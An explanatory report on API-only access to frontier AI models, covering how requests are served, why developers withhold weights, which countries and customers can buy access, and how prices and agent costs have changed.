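# Does API-only access to frontier AI models spread benefits or entrench dependence?

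## What renting a frontier model means

API-only access means that customers can use an artificial intelligence (AI) model through services its developer controls or licenses, but never receive the model itself. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet and get answers back. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and most of them reach users this way. A few companies keep these models on machines they control and charge by use.

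People disagree about how renting a frontier model affects customers. Renting lets small firms and poor countries use models they could not have built, but it leaves them with no copy of the model to fall back on if the service stops or the terms get worse. Both claims depend on what the customer receives and what the seller keeps.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose an insurer in Nairobi wants its claims software to summarise policyholders' letters. For each letter, the software adds an instruction ("summarise this in three sentences") and a key that identifies the insurer's account, then sends everything over the internet to a provider, a company that sells use of a model. The provider is usually the model's developer or a cloud company that the developer has licensed. Its system checks the key and splits the text into tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word.

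The tokens then go to machines that hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Running the model to produce answers is called inference, and it happens after the developer has finished training. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. The provider sends only the text back, so the summary appears on a claims handler's screen while the weights stay on the machines that ran the model.

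*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms "rent intelligence on demand". Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge separately for the tokens the customer sends and the tokens the model writes. Written tokens cost more because a model can read a prompt in a single pass but must compose its answer one token at a time. Some models also write out their working before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. Providers steeply discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a standing instruction.

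Providers set rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens the insurer can use in a given time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page allows customers on the "Build" tier 5,000 requests and 1,000,000 tokens a minute, and the limits rise as a customer spends more. If each letter takes 1,000 tokens, the insurer would reach the token cap first, at 1,000 letters a minute. That is ample for an insurer but tight for a company with millions of users. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* sets separate caps on input and output tokens, and a request over the limit returns an error message with the required wait time. OpenAI says its limits keep one heavy user from slowing the service for everyone else.

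### Who controls what

The table compares the API with three other ways to use a model: subscribing to a chat service, using a closed model that a cloud company resells, and running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, subject to its licence.

| Arrangement | Weights | Version | Price | Logs of use | Permission to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat subscription | Developer | Developer; the user picks from a menu | Developer, usually a monthly fee | Developer | Developer, through account rules |
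| API | Developer | Developer; the customer can sometimes fix a version | Developer, mostly per token | Developer; the customer can keep its own copies | Developer, through terms and rate limits |
| Cloud resale of a closed model | Developer, by licence to the cloud company | Developer and cloud company | Developer and cloud company, by contract | Cloud company, developer or both, by contract | Developer and cloud company |
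| Downloaded open-weight model | User holds a copy | User | No meter; the user pays for machines and power | User | Licence; the developer cannot take the copy back |

Buying a model through a cloud provider can put little distance between the customer and the developer. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as directly. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* says that under one of the Amazon arrangements, Anthropic manages usage limits itself and does not use Amazon's quota system.

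Software tuned to one model's behavior can go wrong when the model changes, so OpenAI offers "snapshots", fixed versions that customers can keep using. Customers can use a snapshot only as long as OpenAI continues to serve it.

Some models sold through an API can also be downloaded. Many companies run these open-weight models on their own machines and charge by the token, and the insurer's software can use such a service in the same way as a closed model's API. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling inference in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year. Most of them served open-weight models, and more than twenty offered some of the same ones. A customer using an open-weight model can switch to another host or download the weights and run the model itself. A closed model is available only from its developer or from companies the developer has licensed to serve it.

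### Why developers kept the weights

The reasons for selling access to models while withholding the models themselves date from 2020 to 2022, when the models were far weaker and the market hardly existed. Those reasons are now historical, but the industry still follows the pattern they set.

In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, a model able to write coherent paragraphs, and worried that people would use it for things like phishing emails. It released larger and larger versions in stages, saw no significant misuse, and published the full weights. It did not publish the much stronger GPT-3. When OpenAI (2020) opened its API to a limited group of testers, it gave three reasons for this decision. Selling access would pay for research, safety and policy work. Models of this size were so difficult and expensive to run that few besides large companies could have used the weights, whereas an API might let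 smaller businesses use the model. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or ending access to the API, whereas it could not recall published weights.

The second reason bears most directly on access. It is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, because a developer can release the weights and still offer an API. Companies already host open-weight models and rent them to small customers. Only the need for revenue and the wish to police misuse require the developer to keep the weights private.

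In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned the safety reason into a general theory. He wrote that software is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the weights hands over both, but one who runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool while keeping the information. The developer can then control use by vetting customers, banning some purposes, setting quotas and watching for abuse. It can also control modification, so that users can't train the safety features away. Publishing part of the information does not work as a compromise. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and got the full model.

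OpenAI's control extended to the kinds of products its customers could build. Shevlane reports that the company wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but would probably allow a bot that answered only mathematics questions. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022.

Shevlane gave two replies to the objection that all this centralises power in the developer's hands. The first is that governments or independent bodies, rather than the developer, could set the rules of access. The second is that giving everyone the weights would not spread power as much as people assume. Each user could use the model freely but would have no say over how others use it, and many AI tools, such as workplace surveillance software, mostly help those who already have authority or money.

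The second reply is a fair warning against equating "open" with "equal". The first is weaker because it depends on institutions that structured access does not create. Two years later, in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) still found no expert agreement on who should get what kind of access, and little data to settle the question. They warned that too much restriction could centralise power, while too little could let unsafe models spread irreversibly.

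In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a developer cannot cut off someone who never contacts its servers. OpenAI also acknowledged in the submission that open weights help academic research and let people run and modify models for their own ends. In 2025 it released an open-weight language model, though not its flagship.

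Other developers followed the 2020 pattern. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, found that API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of 95 notable models, and that API-only releases had risen steadily since 2020.

### Who sells frontier models, and from where

In late 2026, the main sellers of closed frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk's SpaceX sells a fourth family, Grok. The leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

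Revenue is more concentrated than that list suggests. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates, extrapolating from recent months, that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in August 2026. Estimates for the whole generative AI industry ran from about $175 billion in June to nearly $200 billion, so the two companies take roughly half to three fifths of it. This share is imprecise because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. The Decoder reports a share of 89 percent, but from an analysis of only 34 AI start-ups, which leaves out Google.

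The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, themselves rent most of the computing power they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also sells a model that competes with Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

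Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and no more than one from any other country. Its web summary gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, which is about the same ratio. The count comes from a hand-picked list, so it shows roughly where prominent models originate but doesn't cover every model.

The United States and China are often said to have 90 percent of the world's AI computing power between them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives this figure, which is based on data from June 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That puts their combined share at about 82 percent, with the United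 States far ahead.

### Two answers

The two sides do not dispute much of this. They differ over which part of it matters most to the people who rent.

Renting spares users the cost of building. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive. Woodward and Rogoyski, two University of Surrey researchers, are worried about dependence, but they still conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for states starting with little capability. The insurer in Nairobi pays none of these costs up front. It pays only for the letters it processes, and it uses the same model as a bank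 in New York. When the developer releases a better model, the insurer can switch to it without buying any machines, and the price of any given level of ability has been falling fast.

Having the weights would not change this for most users. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, all of which must be loaded onto specialised hardware for the model to answer at a reasonable speed. On this view, most users can only rent a frontier model, use a weaker one, or do without, so a developer that sells access to everyone does more for them than one that publishes weights only large companies can run.

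On the other view, renting leaves control with the seller. Under API-only access, the developer, or a cloud company it has licensed, decides the price, version and permitted uses, and can change them after a customer has built a business around them. Customers' payments help fund the next model but give them no ownership of the current one. The seller's government can also restrict access. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Customers who had bought access through cloud companies lost it too, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". They grant that sellers have a strong commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, whose money they need, but point out that the order overrode it.

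On this view, the real benefits of renting make the problem worse, because customers move more work onto a more useful service and then stand to lose more if the terms change. CNAS finds that most governments with their own model projects understand sovereignty practically, as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without relying on a foreign company's API. A country without that ability may still want a share of the income from AI, through taxes, better prices or a say in the rules. It would then be negotiating with foreign companies and the government behind them, which can withdraw a service its economy depends on.

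## Which countries and customers can buy access

An insurer in Nairobi is allowed to buy access to a frontier model because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell in Kenya. To use the model, it also needs a payment method these companies accept, an internet connection that stays up through the working day, and an employee who sees a use for it. When a company says its model is "available" in a country, it means only that customers there are allowed to buy access. Many of them lack the means to buy it, and others could but never use the model.

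### The country lists

Each company publishes a list of where it sells and turns away customers elsewhere. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for its Gemini API, in versions from about April to June 2026. Population figures are approximate.

| Countries | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
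| China (with Hong Kong and Macao), Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | No | No | No | 1.7 billion |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes | 28 million |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No | 100 million |
| Ethiopia, DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan, Libya, Nicaragua, Central African Republic, Eritrea | Yes | No | Yes | 420 million |

The countries in the top row hold more than a fifth of the world's population, though about four in five of those people live in China, which has strong models of its own. Anthropic leaves out another 14 countries with about 550 million people in total. Most of them are poor, and several are at war. The number of names on a provider's list is a poor measure of access because some of the places listed have no inhabitants, such as Heard Island and McDonald Islands on Google's list.

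OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists cover their chat services, while Google's covers its API. Google suggests that developers in countries not on its list try Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so developers in a country marked "no" in Google's column may still be able to get access.

American sanctions only partly explain where AI companies sell access. The United States embargoes most trade with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, although it permits some internet services there. Its sanctions on Russia and Belarus are broad but fall short of a full embargo. It has no general embargo on China, and the companies stay out of that market largely by choice.

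All three companies are American and answer to the same sanctions law, so if one of them sells in a country, the law is probably not what stops the other two. By that test, OpenAI has chosen to leave out Venezuela, Google to leave Afghanistan and Myanmar off its API list, and Anthropic to leave out all 14 of its extra countries. The test is crude, because sanctions on particular banks and officials can make a country risky to serve without banning sales there, and some companies are willing to take more legal risk than others.

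A company can also keep a country off its list after the main legal reason for excluding it has gone. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that the US government had announced the end of its trade embargo on Syria in December 2025, and asked OpenAI to reconsider. Months later, none of the three lists included Syria.

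### Customers with the wrong owners

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get around Anthropic's list of supported regions by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Anthropic then barred any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), a lawyer who follows the industry called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company. He expected a modest commercial effect, because many Chinese groups had already turned to Chinese models. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which suggests that many customers had been buying through subsidiaries.

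Under this rule, a customer in a supported country can now be refused because of who owns it. If a Chinese group bought 60 percent of the Nairobi insurer, the insurer would lose Claude even if it stayed in Nairobi. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the current wording also covers organisations that people in an unsupported region control by means other than majority ownership. The rule covers employees too, so a Russian company's engineer in Berlin may not use Claude, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains. Meduza found Anthropic's country list identical to the version from May, although Russian outlets had mistaken a November 2026 update for a new restriction.

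Such a rule is difficult to enforce. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had still been reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and says that Anthropic was increasing its efforts to detect such access. OpenAI is also policing indirect access. From November 20, 2026, it screens third-party services that give their customers direct access to its models, and these services must investigate suspected violations. Small developers often buy through such services, so tighter screening could also deprive some customers of a convenient way to buy access, even in countries where OpenAI is willing to sell.

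### Paying, proving who you are, and getting online

Customers who are allowed to buy access still need a payment method the provider accepts. In 2025 Anthropic took credit and debit cards but not PayPal or Venmo, and it accepted bank transfers only from API customers on monthly invoices, through the American ACH system. This suits an insurer with a corporate card, but a freelance programmer in Nairobi who keeps her money in a mobile wallet must first find a way to spend it by card.

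Currency can be a barrier too. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT Go, its cheap subscription, to 16 Asian countries in October 2025, customers in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines and Pakistan could pay in local currency. Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025) reports that customers in the other eleven would pay about five US dollars. Those countries include Afghanistan, Myanmar and Nepal, where getting a card that works for online dollar payments is harder than finding the five dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta to provide ChatGPT Plus, a more expensive subscription, to all Maltese citizens. Selling through a government in this way could get around the card problem, though Malta is small and rich and needed the help less than most countries.

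OpenAI and Anthropic also use personal details to work out where a customer is based. Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported location to log in to its chat service, according to *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that OpenAI will block anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country. Some customers who travel to such a country get error messages after they return home, until they clear their browser's cookies.

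These checks can shut out people the written rules allow. In October 2026 a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa wrote that Anthropic had asked him to verify his identity, then blocked his account as soon as he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for a subscription. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected similar complaints from people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's regional policy has no rule about nationality, and some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. The evidence is a handful of social media reports, and Anthropic had not commented, so the passport may not have been the cause. One man's appeal failed, and another received a letter that did not specify which rule he had broken.

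The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are offline, more than the combined population of the countries that all three companies exclude. Many others lack an affordable device or the skills to use one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that access to electricity varies widely between countries, and that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone.

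API access partly eases this problem, because the company that builds the product needs an internet connection but its customers may not. The Nairobi insurer could send a model's answer to a policyholder as a text message. The World Bank is working on "small AI", modest tools that run on everyday devices, such as handheld tuberculosis screening that does not need constant broadband. For a clinic with unreliable internet, such a tool may be more useful than API access to a frontier model.

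### Who uses the models

Less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank. These countries have roughly 8 percent of the world's people. OpenAI's list of supported countries includes all of them except North Korea and Syria, so lack of permission explains very little of the gap. Lack of internet access explains much more. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, which would make them perhaps 3 percent of the world's internet users. Their share of ChatGPT use is still well below that, and cost, language and the kinds of work people do are plausible reasons.

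The World Bank's figure covers only ChatGPT. It leaves out Claude, Gemini and the Chinese open-weight models, and it would also miss most API use. For example, a claims handler who reads an API-generated summary inside an insurer's software is using a frontier model but wouldn't appear in a count of ChatGPT users. API use by firms in poor countries could therefore be larger or smaller than the chat figures suggest.

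Middle-income countries look quite different. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that Brazil is one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users, and that the number of users there nearly doubled in a year. Brazil's rank partly reflects its population of more than 200 million, and OpenAI, which is opening an office there, has an incentive to advertise the growth. Even so, heavy use is not confined to rich countries.

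The *World Development Report* finds that business adoption of AI in developing countries has surged and now matches the American rate, but also that developing countries still lag. These findings are easier to reconcile because the report also finds wider gaps for more complex uses and between small and large firms. A shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its lending around a model both count as adopters. Fewer jobs in developing countries suit AI, but the World Bank finds that this explains only part of the lag. Firms that have not adopted AI mostly blame lack of knowledge and high costs.

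For most of the world's poor, the supported-country list is not the main obstacle to access. The exceptions are people in places like Cuba, where all three companies refuse to sell and there is no domestic AI industry to provide an alternative.

### Models for chosen customers

Country lists hardly matter for a few models, because the developer picks each customer individually. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. It later reserved Mythos 5 for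 chosen customers as well.

Anthropic chose these organisations for their role in the world's software. That choice is easy to defend, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the insurer in Nairobi. But American companies make much of the software that everyone uses, so a programme that selects this way will mostly admit American companies. Its members also won't examine the insurer's own claims system, or the payment software that a Kenyan bank wrote for itself. Those organisations must wait for a model of similar strength to go on general sale, and they are at risk if attackers get one first.

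OpenAI restricted sales of GPT-5.6 for a much shorter period. From June 26, 2026, only about twenty vetted organisations could use it, after the American government asked for a staggered release. General sale began on July 9. The Substack writer Okhodjaev, who covers these events from the standpoint of Central Asian institutions, points out that most countries in that region were on OpenAI's list throughout. Being on the list did not give them access to the model during those two weeks.

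For most work, a country that can buy only the second-best model still has access. If a model summarises a policyholder's letter well enough, it is no less useful to the insurer because a better one exists elsewhere. Most office tasks are like this, so waiting two weeks, or even six months, for a better model does little harm.

Lacking the strongest model matters more when a model's value depends on what other people have. A bank defending its systems needs to be at least as well equipped as its attackers. Trading firms and drug companies racing rivals to a patent are in much the same position. For them, the second-best model may be worth little if a competitor has the best one, and a long exclusion could do damage that later access would not undo. A country whose firms can buy every model except the strongest therefore has effective access for most purposes, but not for some of the most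 valuable ones.

Okhodjaev notes that nobody had published the criteria for choosing which organisations got access to GPT-5.6, and that there was no way to appeal. A Kenyan bank that wanted to join the twenty chosen organisations would not have known what to put in its application or whom to send it to.

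## What access costs and how much of it can be bought

A customer who is allowed to use a frontier model still has to pay for it, and the provider may limit how much access they can buy. Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on what the customer wants. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as summarising a letter as well as GPT-4 could in 2023, has fallen very fast. The price per token of the best model available has gone up and down with no clear trend. The cost of a finished task can rise while token prices fall, because AI agents (models that work through a long job in many steps) use far more tokens than chatbots.

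### The price of a fixed ability

In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, an average that assumes three tokens sent for each token written. By December 2024 Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 cost 12 cents and scored 53 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with GPT-4's 33 percent. Both prices come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI that covered six tests. For each test, Epoch chose a score and fitted a trend to the prices of the models that were the cheapest yet to reach it. The price of reaching the chosen score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold.

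Other estimates from similar data are much smaller. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The table puts the three estimates on one scale. Its last column shows what $100 of use in January 2024 would have cost 27 months later if each rate had held.

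| Estimate | What it follows | Times cheaper each year | $100 of use becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Language models as a group, adjusted for quality | About 2 | About $20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test, for the best deals at each score | 5 to 10 | $0.60 to $2.70 |
| Epoch AI | Price per token of the cheapest model above a score | 9 to 900 (median 50) | About 1.5 cents at the median |

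The OECD's index covers language models as a group, so it is probably closer to what a typical customer pays. Gundlach and colleagues' headline figure covers only the best deals, because they drop any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. When they included those models, the yearly fall shrank by almost half. The fall also depends on how good a model the customer needs. Prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores on the science test but only 1.7-fold at the lowest, which is slower than the OECD's average.

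The gap between Gundlach and colleagues' estimate and Epoch AI's is harder to explain. Epoch AI used the price per token and left out reasoning models, which write out their working at length. Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of running the whole test, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. This difference may account for only a little of the gap. When Epoch AI checked six of its trends against whole-test costs, the largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold fall a year. Gundlach and colleagues also note that their data start in April 2024 and so miss the market's first years, but Epoch AI found that prices fell fastest after January 2024.

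I give more weight to sample size. Epoch AI fitted some trends to as few as four prices, which can easily produce a very steep line, while Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices for the science test alone. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest price falls it found were recent and might not last. The best available guide for a customer who shops around is a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. Halving each year is a safer assumption for a customer who doesn't.

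Customers get these savings only if they change models. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed the old Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while the newer Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. A firm whose software still used the old model was paying almost four times as much for worse answers. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that prices for old models can even rise when the cheapest hosts stop offering them.

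Some of the fall in price would be difficult for any provider to reverse. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, since competition between hosts should keep those prices close to the cost of the hardware, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. Prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they credit to better algorithms. The rest of the overall fall comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, and a provider facing less competition could reverse the part that came from lower margins.

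### The price of the best model

A bank that always uses the strongest model has saved far less than this. The table gives each provider's list price per million tokens, with the input price before the slash and the output price after it. The latest prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

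| Provider | An earlier flagship | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023): $30 / $60 | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025): $15 / $75 | Claude Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): $1.25 / $10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $2 / $12 | Gemini 4 Carbon: $4 / $20 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge more for their best model than they did in May. OpenAI and Anthropic still charge far less than they once did, and both have cut prices since the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each cost $10 and $50. Google started with a low price and has raised it at every step. Part of the increase since May also depends on which model counts as "best", because Anthropic has added the Fable line above Opus, and the current Opus costs less than the Opus of May.

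In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the Wuhan University economist Du (2026) used 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, sorting models into three price bands and fitting a steady yearly decline to each. Prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest band and every 1.55 years in the middle band. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, and the fitted line explained only 3 percent of their variation.

The result is weaker than it looks, because Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million tokens sent. If a provider cuts the price of its best model to $4, Du no longer counts it as a flagship, which is why Gemini 4 Carbon is excluded. The definition therefore hides some of the price cuts Du was looking for. The providers' own price lists don't have this problem, and they don't show a steady decline in prices either.

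This hardly matters for most customers. The Nairobi insurer needs a model that can summarise a letter, and the price of that ability keeps falling whatever the newest model costs. But customers who have to keep up with rivals must keep paying for frontier models, and the price of frontier models has no obvious tendency to fall.

### The cost of a finished task

A customer's bill depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. A chatbot reads a question once and writes an answer. An agent reads its instructions, then repeatedly takes a step such as opening a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. At every step the model rereads the whole history, and the provider charges for it again.

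Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to the history, and the model rereads the whole history at every step. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, although the final history contains only about 100,000. If the agent took twice as many steps, the model would read about four times as many tokens.

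At Fable 5.2's prices, all that reading costs $20.40, and the 25,000 tokens the model wrote cost another $1. Almost everyone running an agent would use caching, which discounts text that a customer sends repeatedly. Storing new text costs $10 per million tokens, and reading it back costs 20 cents. Caching lowers the cost of the reading to $1.49 and of the whole job to about $2.50. Software that handles the cache badly can cost eight times as much to run for the same result.

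Agents can cost less than this. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 70.5 cents, or 52.5 cents with caching, both including 8 cents for the hour of running time. At the other extreme, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies that each do part of a job. A thousand of the $2.50 jobs would cost $2,500.

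The OECD argues that agents multiply token use by orders of magnitude and could raise the effective cost of using AI, especially for firms that use it heavily, but it gives no token counts. Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence from the cost of testing models. Each level of ability became much cheaper, but newer models were bigger and produced longer reasoning, so the cost of running one well-known coding test stayed roughly flat and the cost of the science test rose. Running the coding test on some models cost thousands of dollars. Customers who bought the newer models got more ability for their money, so the higher bill is not a price rise in the ordinary sense, but a firm that keeps up with the frontier can't expect its bill to shrink.

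### What a day's income buys

The table compares a short request for advice (500 tokens sent and 500 written) with the 50-step agent job. Average income per person is very roughly $240 a day in the United States, $6 in Kenya and $1.50 in Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries. The cheap model is GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells at 10 cents per million tokens sent and 50 cents per million written. The best model is Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost the same for the advice.

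| Task | Cost | Share of a day's income: Malawi | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, cheap model | $0.0003 | 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |
| Advice, best model | $0.024 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Agent job, with caching | $2.50 | 170% | 42% | 1% |
| Agent job, without caching | $21.40 | 1,400% | 360% | 9% |

A charity could afford to give a whole district advice from a cheap model. If a thousand farmers each asked one question a day, the charity would pay 30 cents a day. An occasional question to even the best model is affordable at 2.4 cents, although the cost rises to about 10 cents if the model writes 2,000 tokens of working before its answer, and rises further in a language that the model splits into more tokens. The agent job, however, costs an average American a few minutes' income and an average Malawian more than a day and a half's. Most people live on less than the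 average, since national income includes company profits and government spending.

A business would compare the price with the wage it saves. Suppose the job would take a person on the country's average income half a day. The American firm would spend $2.50 to save $120 of labour, while the Kenyan firm would spend the same to save $3. For the Malawian firm, the worker would be cheaper than the agent. Skilled workers earn more than the average in all three countries, so the real savings are larger, but the gap between the countries remains. Because the price is the same everywhere, agents are most profitable where wages are high, and firms in poor countries have less reason to adopt them even when they can afford to.

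That argument applies to work a person could have done anyway. If the nearest specialist is 200 kilometres away, the model's answer doesn't replace local work, and its value depends little on local wages.

### Free use and discounts

Some use is free. In May 2026, the free tier of Google's API covered the company's smaller models and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, its best model at the time. A Google Flash model, from the company's mid-priced line, is still free under the latest terms. Google improves its products using what free customers send, but not what paying customers send. A student may accept those terms, but an insurer could hardly send its policyholders' letters under them. The free plan for Anthropic's chat service includes the Sonnet and Haiku models but not Opus or Fable. Anthropic also gives new API customers a small amount of free credit.

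Providers have tried charging less in poorer countries for chat subscriptions, such as the five-dollar ChatGPT Go, but not in their API price lists, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each quote one global rate per model. The only regional adjustment is a surcharge of about 10 percent, which all three companies apply to recent models when a customer needs data processed in a particular region. If Kenya's regulator required insurers to keep customer data within a given region, they would pay more than competitors with no such rule.

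OpenAI and Anthropic charge any customer half price for requests that can wait in a queue. If each letter is 1,000 tokens long and each summary is 100, the insurer would pay $120 to summarize 10,000 letters with GPT-6.2 Astra, or $60 if it sent them overnight. GPT-6 Luna would cost $1.50 with no wait. Volume discounts are open only to big customers. Anthropic negotiates them case by case, and says that academic and research discounts "may be available".

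### Whether today's prices can last

*The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) argues that providers have been selling access below cost. If so, their investors are paying for part of today's access, and that subsidy could end. Tunguz, a venture investor, points out that OpenAI's flagship price fell and then rose again, and that Google had been raising prices across its range. In his view, companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want customers, and raise them when cash is short.

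Price lists are poor evidence for this because they do not show providers' costs. Tunguz compares successive models under one brand name as though they were the same product, but a new model may cost more because it is larger. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained any of the price falls. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently cut prices, so prices have not simply kept rising since Tunguz wrote.

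Du argues the opposite, that flagship prices are well above cost. In early 2025 DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 at 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected its market power, since no firm could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive to run. This assumes that DeepSeek was selling R1 at a profit, which is the point in dispute.

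I think most API prices probably cover the machines and electricity needed to answer a request, but not the full cost of training the model. Many companies host open-weight models that they did not train, and they have no reason to keep selling answers at a loss, so their low prices suggest that running a capable model is cheap. If so, a provider that stopped subsidising its training costs could raise the price of its newest model a good deal, but competition would hold down the price of abilities that open-weight models already have. Customers who cannot easily switch providers would be the most exposed to price rises.

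Google announced two price rises in advance. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on December 1, 2026, when its promotional price of $2 and $10 ended, and the price of the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. A careful customer could plan for both changes, but a start-up that had set its own prices in November would still have seen its largest bill double in December.

### Rate limits and spending caps

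Providers limit how much a customer can buy, even if the customer could afford more. They set rate limits and monthly spending caps that depend on the customer's tier, and new customers start in one of the lowest tiers.

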